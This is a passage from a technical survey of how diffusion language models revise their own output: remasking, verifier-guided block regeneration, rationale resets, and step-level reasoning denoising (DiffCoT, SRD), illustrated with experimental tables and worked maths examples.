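| GSM8K | 58% | 1.0% | 1 of 30 |
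| HumanEval | 89% | 0.2% | 0 of 30 |
| MBPP | 100% | 0.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Logical deduction | 100% | 0.1% | 0 of 30 |

The model changed many tokens but later changed most of them back, a pattern much like the flip-flops in masked models. Accuracy did not change on any task.

At Sumi's overall accuracy, about 20 of the 30 GSM8K answers would have been wrong at the start, so a lack of errors to fix can't explain the result. Still, finding no repairs among 20 wrong answers is compatible with a true repair rate of up to about 14%, so the test rules out only frequent correction. Ye and colleagues call their tests directional and suggest that the model may be unable to improve an answer once it has written it. They also note that the extra passes did not target likely errors, and a decoder that does might perform better.

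## Why a reopened error often comes back

When a decoder blanks a wrong token, the network usually writes the same one again, as the flip-flop rates under WINO showed. Blanking the neighbouring tokens didn't help, but text further away could still have been causing the error to return. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that distant text often does cause this. In the pen problem, if the decoder blanks only the first 26, the network has to predict that number from text that already subtracts 5 from 26.

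### Finding the wrong cell is not enough

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, studied reopened errors in Sudoku, where every error is easy to identify because each cell has exactly one right digit. They fine-tuned LLaDA 8B on worked solutions to 4 × 4 puzzles and tested it on 190 others, using a decoder that could remask cells when its confidence was low. It left 84 of the 190 unsolved.

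They compared two ways of finding the wrong cells. The first was the network's confidence in its top guess, the kind of signal most remasking decoders use. The second was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell wrong cells from right ones using the network's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes for each position). They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong cell is ranked as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On the final puzzles, the probe scored 0.838 and confidence scored 0.685. At the pass that first filled a cell, while it was still blank in the input, the probe scored 0.866 and confidence scored 0.732. The network therefore already contains information about a likely mistake when it makes the mistake.

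Some of this could come from telling hard puzzles from easy ones, so Oh and colleagues also compared cells within the same puzzle. A similar detector scored 0.817 there, while confidence scored 0.489, no better than chance.

Repairing the errors was much harder than finding them. When Oh and colleagues blanked one wrong cell and kept everything else, the network gave the old wrong digit an average probability of 0.869. When they waited sixteen passes before blanking the cell, the average was 0.962. The averages cover different sets of cells, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a rise if later text builds on the error.

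They then used the known solutions to reopen exactly the wrong cells, an advantage that no real decoder has. In some runs they also reopened reasoning text, going back a set number of passes (from 0 to 64 of the 128) before the first wrong cell. Of the 84 failures, 77 had wrong cells that the decoder could reopen.

| What the decoder reopened | Puzzles repaired (of 77) |
|---|---|
| Only the wrong cells | 6 |
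| Wrong cells and some reasoning, best fixed distance back | 13 |
| Wrong cells and some reasoning, best distance for each puzzle, picked with the answer known | 15 |

Reopening some of the reasoning doubled the number of repairs, so the retained text explains part of the problem, but it may not explain all of it. Even the most favourable setting left 62 puzzles unsolved. The model may be unable to solve some of these even from a fresh start, in which case reopening more of the reasoning wouldn't help, but Oh and colleagues don't report how many.

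Errors that read smoothly are also hard to detect. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) describes a diffusion model that can insert and delete tokens as well as replace them. In one test, the original "Let's break" was changed to "Let break", and the model left the error in place and finished in one pass. In other failures, it treated inserted junk as a valid beginning and continued from it. The test covered only six runs, but the failures in them came where the damaged text was locally fluent or where the model built on the damage.

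### Reopening the answer but keeping the reasoning

Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested the same mechanism by adding new information while a model was still writing. They used Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA (an improved version of LLaDA) on 150 multiple-choice questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Each response had a slot for evidence, 64 tokens for the reasoning, which they call the rationale, and one token for the answer letter. Each run went as follows:

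1. The model starts denoising with the evidence slot empty.
2. At pass 20 of 32, evidence appears in the slot. It is either correct (the sentences that support the right answer), corrupted (the same sentences with a wrong option swapped in) or absent (a message that no verified passage is available).
3. At pass 24, the decoder does one of three things. It carries on, blanks only the answer (an answer reset), or blanks both the rationale and the answer (a path reset).
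4. After either reset, the model refills the blanks, finishing the rationale before the answer.

The table shows the results in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Intervention | Right answer, correct evidence | Right answer, no evidence | Right answer, corrupted evidence | False answer, corrupted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 41.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
| Answer reset | 55.6 | 42.0 | 37.1 | 51.1 |
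| Path reset | 96.7 | 33.6 | 8.7 | 90.0 |

Without a reset, the evidence made no difference, because the decoder had committed every answer letter before pass 20. Resetting the answer helped surprisingly little. Even with the supporting sentences in the context and the answer blanked out, the models chose wrongly 44% of the time. The old rationale was the only difference between this condition and the one that reached 96.7% accuracy.

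A path reset also rewrites more text, which might change accuracy by itself. Liao and Li therefore subtract its effect when there is no evidence:

(96.7 − 55.6) − (33.6 − 42.0) ≈ 49.6 points

The effect is less general when the model has to write a short answer instead of picking a letter. On 100 new questions without options, the percentages of exactly right answers after correct evidence were as follows.

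| Model | Answer reset | Path reset | Fresh start with the evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| LLaDA | 8 | 54 | 57 |
| iLLaDA | 4 | 67 | 70 |

Reopening the rationale added 46 points in LLaDA and 63 in iLLaDA but only 1 in Dream, which used the evidence about equally well with its old rationale in place. It isn't clear why. Dream did show a 41-point effect on the multiple-choice questions, so the answer format seems to matter as well as the model.

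The last column suggests that a path reset works about as well as starting again, which makes sense because it discards everything the model has written. The 96.7% therefore mostly measures how well the models can read an answer out of a passage, and is weak evidence of whether they can find their own mistakes.

### What the old reasoning carries

To check that the content of the rationale was responsible, Liao and Li copied the tokens of a rationale from a run with one kind of evidence into a run on the same question with the opposite kind, blanked the answer, and let the model fill it in. Evidence arrived at pass 2 in these runs, so the model wrote most of each rationale with the evidence available. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models.

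| Rationale in place | Run with correct evidence | Run with corrupted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own | 70.4 | 29.1 |
| From a run with the opposite evidence | 54.0 | 48.2 |
| The same opposite rationale, shuffled | 86.2 | 23.8 |
| Blank | 96.9 | 9.1 |

A misleading rationale lowered accuracy by 16 points even though the right evidence was present. A good rationale raised it by 19 points when the evidence was false, so retained reasoning can also protect a correct answer. Shuffling the words of the misleading rationale removed most of the drop, which suggests that coherent sentences cause the effect. But shuffling also makes the text less fluent, and Liao and Li note that the test can't separate the effect of fluency from that of meaning.

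More surprisingly, a run's own rationale, written with correct evidence available, led to worse answers than a blank one (70.4% against 96.9%). One likely reason is that these models often fix an answer before they finish reasoning, and the reasoning then forms around it. In a separate arithmetic test, LLaDA had committed 78% of its answers by pass 2. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that a final answer can become permanent while the reasoning before it in the text is still unresolved. In a test with a marked slot for the answer, delaying that slot gave higher accuracy on all three models than an equal delay at reasoning positions. The marked slot made models commit the answer earlier, though, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary text.

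If a few tokens carried the old decision, a decoder could reopen those and keep the rest. Liao and Li looked for such tokens on 50 questions with Dream and LLaDA. They blanked each rationale token in turn, measured how much the probability of the current answer changed, and then reopened the most influential tokens along with the answer. With correct evidence, resetting only the answer gave 46% accuracy. Also reopening the most influential half of the rationale raised this to 66%, compared with 49% for a random half. Reopening the top three quarters gave 70%, and reopening all 64 tokens gave 99%.

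Even the 16 tokens that seemed to matter least lowered the score by 29 points when they stayed. Support for an answer is spread across the text, and no ranking of single tokens captured it. This helps explain why token-level remasking changes so little. WINO reopened about ten tokens in a 256-token answer, and the remaining tokens would usually be enough to reproduce what was there before.

### New context can be good or bad

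The path reset made models follow whatever evidence was present, so they gave the false answer 90.0% of the time when that evidence was corrupted. Partial resets had the same effect, and reopening the most influential half of the rationale raised the rate of false answers from 30% to 75%. Liao and Li conclude that a system that revises its text like this needs a separate way to judge whether new evidence is trustworthy.

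Without new evidence, reopening the text with the path reset lowered accuracy to 33.6%, compared with 41.3% from leaving the text alone. Reopening can also discard useful work. In the arithmetic test, when correct evidence arrived early, Dream reached 64% if the decoder reopened only the answer, but 38% if it also reopened the rationale.

Ordinary denoising brings no outside evidence into a chain of thought. When the model reopens step 1, the only new context is what it has since written in steps 2 and 3. If those steps are right and didn't depend on a mistake in step 1, reopening step 1 can correct the mistake. If they inherited the mistake, they can lead the model to repeat it. And if step 1 was right but step 3 is wrong, the model may change step 1 to fit the error. Reopening more text can therefore raise both the repair rate and the break rate.

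### Regenerating whole blocks

Oh and colleagues concluded from their Sudoku experiments that a decoder should rewrite a whole region at once and judge the alternatives by their likely outcomes. Their method, DiVR, leaves the generator unchanged and adds a verifier that predicts whether a partly written answer will end up correct.

The verifier's maths training data came from the generator, which wrote four answers to each of 2,000 GSM8K questions. Only the final results were checked, and each partial answer, cut off at the end of a block, got the label of the finished answer it came from. No one has to mark individual steps this way, but a sound opening counts as a failure if the answer later went wrong. The verifier therefore learns how likely a partial answer is to end in a correct result, not whether each step is true.

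The verifier reuses the generator's network with a small set of extra weights, about 1% of its size. It averages the network's final hidden states over the whole response, including the blanks, and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Part of the training loss teaches the score to predict the outcome. The rest compares answers to the same question. If a correct answer has the raw score zᵢ and a wrong one has zⱼ, the loss includes

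log(1 + e^(zⱼ − zᵢ))

which is close to zero when the correct answer scores much higher. The ranking matters because the verifier also has to choose among alternatives.

During generation, the decoder does the following:

1. Fill a block of 32 tokens in the ordinary way.
2. Have the verifier score the text so far.
3. If the score is at least 0.5, or the decoder has already regenerated three times on this problem, go on to the next block.
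4. Otherwise, blank the whole block and sample four new versions of it from the same preceding text.
5. Keep whichever of the five versions scores highest, and continue.

In one GSM8K problem, Mulan has $40, gets $100 from her father, and buys two pairs of jeans at $30 each and a bag for $20. The first block correctly worked out that she had $140 and spent $60 on jeans, and it scored 0.985. The second block added her spending to the $140 and got $220, and the verifier gave it 0.039. Of the four new versions of this block, two repeated the mistake word for word and scored 0.035. The other two subtracted her total spending from $140 and scored 0.997. The decoder kept one of these and reached the right answer, $60. The generator repeated the error as often as it fixed it, so the outcome depended on the verifier scoring the correct versions higher.

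DiVR raised the average accuracy of LLaDA's base model, fine-tuned on GSM8K, from 35.3% to 43.4% over five maths and programming tests. Accuracy on GSM8K alone rose from 68.7% to 78.8%. DiVR fixed 154 of the 413 wrong answers (37%) and broke 20 of the 906 right ones (2.2%). That break rate is far below the roughly 17% at which the breaks would have cancelled out the repairs. Two further runs with different random seeds scored 77.5% and 77.6%, so the gain is robust, though perhaps slightly smaller than in the main run.

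### Revision or selection?

The best-of-four version uses the same verifier without any revision. The generator writes four complete answers and the verifier picks one. The table shows average accuracy over the five tests in percent, with compute relative to ordinary decoding in brackets.

| Generator | Ordinary decoding | DiVR, regenerating blocks | DiVR, best of four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
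| LLaDA base, fine-tuned | 35.3 | 43.4 (1.9–3.5×) | 44.9 (3.7–4.0×) |
| LLaDA instruct | 39.4 | 44.8 (1.6–2.6×) | 49.8 (3.9–4.1×) |
| Dream | 45.0 | 54.8 (1.7–2.9×) | 59.0 (3.8–4.0×) |

Picking among complete answers was more accurate than regenerating blocks for all three generators. Regenerating blocks took less computation, because it samples alternatives only where the verifier flags a problem. When Oh and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 on GSM8K, computation rose from 1.8 to 2.6 times that of ordinary decoding, but accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 79.2%, compared with 82.2% for best-of-four.

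Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. Oh and colleagues kept the regeneration procedure and replaced only the score. Using the generator's own confidence gave 72.2% on GSM8K, and asking the generator whether its partial solution was correct gave 67.9%, slightly below ordinary decoding. Given the same four finished answers, a majority vote scored 75.7%, while choosing the answer with the highest probability did no better than picking at random. At least one of the four was right in 85.4% of problems, so the verifier's 82.2% was close to the maximum possible.

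Even among the repairs that came from regeneration, most began in the first block, where there is no earlier reasoning to keep. This was true of 114 of the 154 on GSM8K, 58 of 59 on Countdown, and 25 of 52 on MATH-500. Regeneration often began there partly because the verifier flagged many failures early. On GSM8K, it flagged the first block of 76% of the answers that would turn out wrong and 22% of those that would turn out right. Oh and colleagues add that the first block often determines how the model interprets the problem, so a new version of a later block keeps any misreading.

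DiVR also never returns to an earlier block. It rewrites the newest one before any later text depends on it, so it avoids the problem of later text supporting an error but doesn't solve it. Its results are good evidence for checking early and often, but they don't show that a model can use later steps to fix earlier ones.

*Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a single early choice can lead to a wrong answer. The researchers took problems that a threshold decoder got wrong but strict left-to-right decoding got right, and found the first step where the two runs differed. They then replayed the failed run, made the decoder fill the leftmost blanks at that step only, and let it regenerate the rest. This repaired 7 to 39 percentage points more of the failures than the same change at a similar earlier step. The test covered two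 models with unusually long blocks, so it is weaker evidence about decoding at the usual length.

Reopening a smaller region works less well. In *LOCKR*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) looked at runs in which the final answer stayed the same for about a quarter of the passes, up to the midpoint of decoding. That settled answer was wrong in 14.9% to 60.5% of all runs, depending on the model and dataset. Their method detects these cases from hidden states, blanks the region around the answer in eight different ways, and uses a trained verifier to choose among the results. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 5.4 points, with 1.8 to 2.6 times the usual computation.

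Zhao and colleagues also measured the limit of this approach on a test set in which half of the settled answers were wrong. An oracle that always chose the best of the eight results reached only 62% to 73% accuracy, which means many of the wrong answers had no correct alternative. This fits the Sudoku result. The method scored between 52% and 68%, so a verifier that picked better would still help.

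### Correct answers that disappear

Denoising can also lose a correct answer. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) recorded the network's guess at the full text on every pass and extracted the answer from each. In one maths problem, the guess was the correct 25 at pass 55 of 64, but the final output was 2. The table compares, in percent, LLaDA 8B's final accuracy with the share of problems for which the right answer appeared on at least one pass. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems.

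| Test | 128-token answers | 256-token answers | 512-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5 / 80.5 | 76.3 / 85.2 | 78.2 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 27.4 / 40.2 | 33.4 / 45.6 | 35.8 / 47.2 |
| SVAMP | 84.0 / 91.3 | 83.3 / 89.3 | 84.7 / 86.7 |
| Countdown | 20.3 / 28.1 | 21.5 / 27.7 | 16.4 / 21.1 |

On GSM8K with 128 tokens, the model guessed the right answer partway through decoding but ended on a wrong one in 12% of problems. The decoder had usually not committed the right answer, so most of these cases don't show revision breaking finished text. In the pen problem, the network might guess 19 for the last token on pass 1, while that position is still masked, and then change it to 21 once the decoder has committed the incorrect 26. The new guess is wrong because it fits the committed text, which contains the error.

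The gap also overstates how much can be recovered, because a model that tries several answers over 64 passes gets credit if any of them is right, even by luck. Wang and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers by taking a vote across all passes, with much more weight on the later ones. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 68.5% to 70.1%, closing about an eighth of the gap. The average gain was about 1.5 points. Giving every pass equal weight lowered GSM8K accuracy to 68.0%.

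They also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that stay the same from pass to pass, without checking whether the answers were correct. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 2.0 points with 128 tokens and by 0.1 with longer answers. On Countdown the gains were large, with accuracy rising from 19.9% to 53.5% at 256 tokens. Rewarding stability could make a model settle faster on wrong answers, but it never lowered accuracy on these tests.

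### Late edits by a model trained to make them

The best time to revise may depend on how much the decoder rewrites at once. DiVR does best when it replaces whole blocks early, but Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* that editing single tokens works better late. Their method, PURL, trains a network to fill masks and overwrite visible tokens in the same pass. Like ProSeCo, it trains on mistakes from the model's own predictions.

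Zheng and colleagues tested when to allow edits on a 125-million-parameter model that solves GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs. Accuracy was 19.0% with no editing, 26.5% with editing allowed throughout, 28.4% when editing began once 60% of the answer was filled, and 30.6% when it began at 90%. In a separate measurement, starting at 90% instead of 60% cut the number of changed tokens per answer from 4.5 to 2.1. They suggest that early edits are made before there is enough context to judge the token. In these programs, half of the main code was still blank after about 87% of the passes.

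The network also has to learn to leave correct tokens alone. When the decoder filled eight tokens per pass, PURL scored 44.1%, compared with 7.5% when trained without the loss on correct visible tokens. Zhang and colleagues had left out that loss because it made their network too confident to flag errors. PURL may need it more because it overwrites tokens directly and chooses where to edit with a separate module instead of a confidence threshold.

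At one or two tokens per pass, PURL beat the other training methods while changing almost no tokens, so its lead there came from filling in tokens better, not from revising them. Editing helped at faster settings. Zheng and colleagues found that turning it on, with the same trained model and filling order, raised accuracy by 6.0 to 10.6 points with no extra passes. The decoder changed only one or two tokens per answer on average.

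## Treating faulty reasoning steps as noise

The methods so far corrupt and repair tokens, but a reasoning mistake usually affects a whole step. Two methods from 2026 therefore treat the step as the unit of noise, so a noisy state is flawed but readable reasoning. In the pen problem, a noisy version of "6 × 4 = 24" might be "6 × 4 = 26", or a remark that leads nowhere. DiffCoT (Cao et al., released in January 2026 and published in the Findings of the ACL in July) takes several attempts at a step and ranks them by how often they lead to the right answer. *Semantic Reasoning Denoising* (Yang, 2026) instead starts from a correct chain and applies named types of error to it.

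### Why an ordinary language model can do the denoising

Masked or random tokens are very different from the text that autoregressive models train on, so converting such a model to token diffusion takes a lot of data. Dream needed 580 billion tokens. But a weak reasoning step is ordinary text, so an autoregressive model can read it as input and write a better version from left to right. Cao and colleagues trained on 300 to 500 problems per dataset, and Yang trained on a few thousand pairs of noisier and cleaner chains. Both trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model.

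Unlike ordinary masked diffusion, working on whole steps also allows a new step to be longer or shorter than the old one and exposes the model to visible mistakes during training. It is slower, however, because the model writes its revisions one token at a time.

In *DiffPO*, Chen, Chai and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of ranking text by quality and treating the ranks as noise levels. For each prompt, they collected six responses from different models and scored them with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. They treated the highest-scoring response as clean and the other five as increasingly noisy as their scores fell. They then trained a separate model to turn any of the five into the best one. They aimed to improve features such as style and format, and they describe the link to diffusion as an analogy.

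### How DiffCoT builds its noise

DiffCoT applies the same ranking to single steps. To collect its training data, Cao and colleagues do the following for each problem:

1. Start from the question and the steps chosen so far.
2. Sample five candidates for the next step.
3. From each candidate, let the model finish the solution eight times. The share of these rollouts that reach the right answer is the candidate's success rate.
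4. Sort the candidates. The one with the highest success rate is the clean version of the step, and the others get noise levels 1 to 4 as their success rates fall.
5. Add the best candidate to the chain and repeat until the solution is complete.

The paper's main text calls this a Monte Carlo tree search, but the procedure in its appendix is greedy and never returns to a candidate it rejected. A GSM8K problem has up to five steps and so takes up to 200 rollouts. In another version of the paper, the model wrote four of the candidates, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, wrote the fifth as a reference. Training then teaches the model to prefer cleaner versions of the steps in a sliding window over noisier ones.

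Cao and colleagues illustrate the data with a problem about a truck that holds 26 pink, 15 green and 24 yellow hard hats. Carl takes 4 pink hats. John takes 6 pink hats and twice as many green ones, which is 12. That leaves 16 pink, 3 green and 24 yellow hats, or 43 in all. The table paraphrases the candidates for the first three steps, with their success rates in brackets. Tied candidates are in arbitrary order.

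| Noise level | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | Carl takes 4 of the 26 pink hats, leaving 22 (0.75) | 16 pink hats and 3 green hats are left (1.0) | The 24 yellow hats are unchanged (1.0) |
| 1 | There are 26 pink hats at first (0.5) | 22 − 6 = 16 pink hats (0.625) | 24 yellow hats remain, unaffected by the removals (0.875) |
| 2 | There are 65 hats at first (0.5) | 26 − 4 = 22, repeating step 1 (0.5) | Yellow hats are unchanged, so there are still 24 (0.875) |
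| 3 | 26 − 4 = ? (0.125) | John takes 6 green hats, leaving 9 (0.125) | There are still 24 yellow hats (0.75) |
| 4 | 26 − 4 = 22 pink hats (0.0) | John takes 6 green hats, leaving 9 (0.0) | 24 yellow hats remain in the truck (0.75) |

### What the success rate measures

In step 2, the two candidates that misread the number of green hats have the lowest rates, as one would hope. Across all five steps, though, only three of the 25 candidates state something false. These are the two in step 2 and one in step 4 that claims 19 pink hats remain. Two more, in step 5, set up a wrong sum, 3 + 19 + 24, which counts the green hats twice. The other 20 are true, though some are incomplete. So for most steps in this example, the noise is reasoning that is unhelpful, repetitive or unfinished.

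The clearest case is in step 1, where the cleanest and noisiest candidates state the same fact. The full sentence about Carl had a success rate of 0.75 (six of eight), and the bare equation had a success rate of 0.0. A gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the two wordings were equally good, so the wording seems to have changed how the model continued. Some of the failures may have had little to do with arithmetic, because the prompt also required exactly five steps and a set answer format.

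Many of the other gaps are too small to be meaningful. With eight rollouts, success rates are multiples of 0.125, and the estimated rate for a candidate that truly succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 0.18. In the other version of the example, the same sentence about yellow hats appears twice among the candidates, with success rates of 0.75 and 0.875. The ranking still gives such candidates different noise levels.

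Ranking the candidates also discards how much their success rates differ. The level 4 candidate has a success rate of 0.0 in step 2 but 0.75 in step 3, where every candidate is true and most rollouts succeed. In LLaDA, a given noise level always means the same chance of masking. A DiffCoT noise level gives only a candidate's rank among five samples, so the model can't determine from the level alone how much to change.

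Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, define reasoning noise by its effect too, but they keep the size of the effect. They place a text z at the start of a solution to question q and define its intensity as

Intensity(z) = P(right answer | q) − P(right answer | q, z)

Any text that lowers the chance of a right answer counts as noise, and Xu and colleagues point out that it may contain no visibly wrong step. They train an autoregressive model to recover from reasoning that opens with such text by continuing it, without changing the opening.

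Their measurements show that readable noise is useful because plausible wrong text lowers accuracy much more than nonsense does. An opening of 256 random tokens lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.9 points. The first fifth of a wrong solution from a smaller model lowered it by 6.9 points, and the first fifth of a wrong solution from the model itself before training lowered it by 14.9. Similarly, in the earlier test, "Japan" misled a network more than "banana" did.

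Noise intensity also depends on which model continues the chain. Late in training, the model's own earlier mistakes lowered its score by only 2.2 points, because it had learned to cope with them. DiffCoT's ranks come from rollouts of the model before training, so they may become less accurate as the model trains. Cao and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation and warn that it may cause instability, especially on harder problems and longer chains.

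Success rates have an advantage over labels of right and wrong, because a true step can still lead the model to a wrong answer, and rewriting that step to be more useful can lead it to the right one. But this also means that "denoising" in DiffCoT covers more than correcting errors, so moving a step to a lower noise level is not evidence that the model has repaired a mistake.

### Errors as operators

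Yang's method, SRD, describes the error itself. Each unit of noise is an operator with four parts:

z = (type, location, original proposition, corrupted proposition)

The corruption operators insert or delete a premise, reverse a relation, replace an intermediate value, reorder steps, or replace a conclusion. Each operator replaces the original proposition in a chain with a corrupted one, and a paired repair action reverses the change.

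The pen problem shows how two operators combine. The correct chain, r₀, is "6 × 4 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19." The operators are:

- z₁ = (value substitution, step 1, "6 × 4 = 24", "6 × 4 = 26")
- z₂ = (conclusion substitution, step 2, "24 − 5 = 19", "26 − 5 = 21")

| State | Step 1 | Step 2 | Operators applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 0 |
| r₁ | 6 × 4 = 26 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 1 |
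| r₂ | 6 × 4 = 26 | 26 − 5 = 21 | 2 |

Yang measures noise by operator distance, the smallest number of operators that turns the correct chain into the corrupted one:

d(r, r₀) = the smallest m for which some z₁, …, zₘ, applied in order, turn r₀ into r

Here r₂ is at distance 2, though a person would probably say that it contains one mistake, the wrong product, which the second step inherits. Distance counts the places that need changing, so a single early mistake can add several units if later steps reuse its result. It also does not measure how much damage each change does, so swapping two independent steps could count the same as a wrong product.

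To undo the corruption, the model removes z₂ first and then z₁. The first repair gives "6 × 4 = 26. 24 − 5 = 19.", which has the right answer but still has a false first step. For this repair, the model has to write 24 in step 2 while step 1 still reads 26, so it must rely on the question rather than the existing text. The earlier experiments with Sudoku and old rationales suggest that this is difficult for masked models, and SRD trains on it directly.

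### Where SRD's wrong chains come from

SRD draws its training chains from three sources:

- **Real failures.** The model answers training questions, and Yang compares each wrong chain with a correct one. A procedure lines up the steps in order and turns each mismatch into the smallest operator that explains it.
- **Synthetic errors.** A sampler picks operators and applies them to a correct chain, so the number and kind of errors are known exactly.
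- **Interpolated chains.** Applying only the first few operators of a sequence gives a state between the correct chain and the fully wrong one, such as r₁ above.

The procedure keeps a sequence of operators only if applying them reproduces the recorded chains and every intermediate state is well formed. These checks show that the operators account for the differences between two chains, but they don't seem to show that each difference is an error. If a failed solution takes a different but valid route in some steps, the procedure could therefore produce operators that rewrite those sound steps to match the reference.

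Yang compared 100 chains from each source on MATH. Interpolated chains were closest to the correct ones in wording and meaning, synthetic errors were moderately far away, and real failures varied most, with some very far away. The mixture lets the model learn from both mild cases and mistakes like those it will encounter in use. Some of the errors are the model's own, which addresses a weakness of the token-level methods that train on random substitutions.

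### Training and inference in SRD

Each training example gives the model the question x, a corrupted chain rₜ, and a number τ = t/T that records how far along the corruption sequence the chain lies. T is the length of the whole sequence. The model first has to write out the operator zₜ and then the whole chain as it was one operator earlier, rₜ₋₁. The loss adds the two tasks:

Loss = E [ − log p(zₜ | rₜ, x, τ) − λ × Σ wⱼ log p(rₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾ | rₜ, x, τ, zₜ) ]

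The sum runs over the tokens j of the cleaner chain, the weights wⱼ are larger where the text has changed, and λ sets the importance of the second task. In the example, the model receives r₂ with τ = 1 and must produce z₂ followed by r₁. The model learns to leave sound reasoning unchanged from correct chains paired with themselves, with τ = 0.

*DiffusER* (2022) corrupts text by inserting, deleting and replacing tokens. Its reverse model first tags the needed edits and then generates the new tokens. SRD follows a similar order but works on propositions instead of tokens.

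At inference, SRD works as follows:

1. The original model, with the adapter switched off, writes a chain of thought. Set τ = 1.
2. The adapted model reads the chain and predicts an operator, along with a cleaner version of the chain.
3. If the operator is empty, stop.
4. Apply the operator's repair to the chain. If the chain doesn't change, stop.
5. Lower τ by 1/K, where K is the maximum number of rounds, and go back to step 2.

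The rewritten chain from step 2 is only a training aid, and the operator alone determines what changes, so a repair to one proposition can't accidentally alter another step. Each revision is also easy to inspect because the operator specifies the error's type and location.

Step 4, the applicability check, tests only whether the edit can be made. If the model proposes changing "6 × 4 = 28" in a chain that doesn't contain that text, the loop ends. But if the model wrongly proposes changing a correct "6 × 4 = 24" to 26, the edit goes through. Avoiding new errors therefore depends on how well the model diagnoses errors, and Yang finds that locating an error is the main difficulty when a chain contains several.

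The values of τ also differ between training and inference. The number of errors in a fresh chain is unknown, so τ always starts at 1 at inference. With K = 4, the model would receive r₁ with τ = 0.75, but in training r₁ was paired with τ = 0.5. A correct first draft also gets τ = 1, although the training examples that teach the model to leave text unchanged had τ = 0. This could make the model more likely to edit correct chains, which matters because the base model already answers most questions correctly on an easy test such as GSM8K.

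Each round requires another call to the model. On MATH, total output rose from 304 tokens with one round to 735 with four and 2,378 with sixteen. Time per problem rose more slowly, from 5.7 to 11.2 seconds, because the decoder can check unchanged text in parallel instead of generating it again token by token.

### How much of diffusion is left

*Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks every discrete diffusion model into a corruption operator, a denoiser, a training objective and a sampler. DiffCoT and SRD have something that plays each of these roles, so it is natural to call them diffusion methods. The usual theory requires more. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (Pauline, Höppe and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe with three parts: a forward process that turns data into noise step by step, a learned reverse process, and a training loss that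 bounds the likelihood of the data. In the forward process, each state depends only on the one before (a Markov chain), and the last state follows a known noise distribution.

| Property | Masked or uniform token diffusion | DiffCoT | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain | Random, with known probabilities | None, since the candidates are separate samples sorted by success rate | One operator at a time |
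| Direct route to any noise level | Yes, by a simple formula | No | No, the operators have to be applied in turn |
| Known final noise | All masks, or random tokens | No | No |
| Training loss | Bound on the likelihood | Preference for cleaner steps over noisier ones | Prediction of the operator and the cleaner chain |

DiffCoT samples all five candidates for a step independently from the same earlier steps and orders them afterwards, so it has no forward chain in the formal sense, in which the level-3 version would be made by corrupting the level-2 version. In the hard-hat problem, for example, "26 − 4 = ?" is not a corrupted version of the statement that there are 65 hats. The highest noise level in the data is the worst of five readable steps, although Cao and colleagues write that it approaches pure white noise.

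SRD has an explicit Markov chain, since each operator acts on the current state and gives the next one. For synthetic errors, the chain is the process that produced the corrupted text. For real failures, it is a reconstruction, because the model wrote the wrong solution in one go and the operators came from comparing it with a correct one. Yang proves that undoing the last operator on a shortest path reduces the distance by exactly one, but this guarantee requires the model to identify the operator correctly, which is the difficult part.

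Neither method ends in a known noise distribution. A token diffusion model can draw a row of masks or random tokens and generate text from it, but SRD has to start from a chain written by another model, and DiffCoT from steps it writes itself. Yang states that SRD uses neither a Gaussian final distribution nor a likelihood-based objective. Corrupting text by edits doesn't rule out either, since Pauline and colleagues count models that insert, delete and replace tokens as discrete diffusion processes.

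Diffusion in a looser sense doesn't need random noise. In *Cold Diffusion*, Bansal, Borgnia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to undo deterministic changes to images, such as blurring, and used them to generate new images. The method needs a corruption D(x, t) that leaves x unchanged at t = 0 and gets more severe as t rises, and a network that estimates the clean image. The sampler alternates between restoring the image and corrupting it again, a little less severely each time.

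SRD comes close to this. It can corrupt a chain by a known amount and uses a network to reverse the corruption, but it never corrupts the chain again after a repair. DiffCoT is further away because it has no function for adding a chosen amount of noise to a given step. It can only sample several versions of a step and then compare their quality. "Diffusion" is therefore a fair description of how SRD builds and repairs its training chains, but an analogy for DiffCoT, which is called "diffusion-styled" in its own paper.

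Cao and colleagues also argue for a closer link, saying that Chen and colleagues proved the denoising process of diffusion models equivalent to preference optimisation, which trains models to favour better responses. Chen and colleagues' derivation in *DiffPO* shows only that training a model to turn a poor response into a better one serves the same goal as training on people's preferences. It does not start from a forward noise process, so it gives DiffCoT neither a diffusion chain nor a likelihood bound.

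The formula for uniform noise uses a known probability of corruption to set how much the denoiser relies on a visible token. Reasoning steps have no such probability, so the model has to learn from examples how much to rely on its own draft. Bansal and colleagues ran into a related problem with blurred images. Their networks' small restoration errors accumulated into visible flaws under the standard sampler, so they designed a different one. SRD also works on its own output after the first round, and Yang relies on the variety of the training chains to keep those inputs similar to what the model saw in training.

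## Sliding windows and noise schedules that respect order

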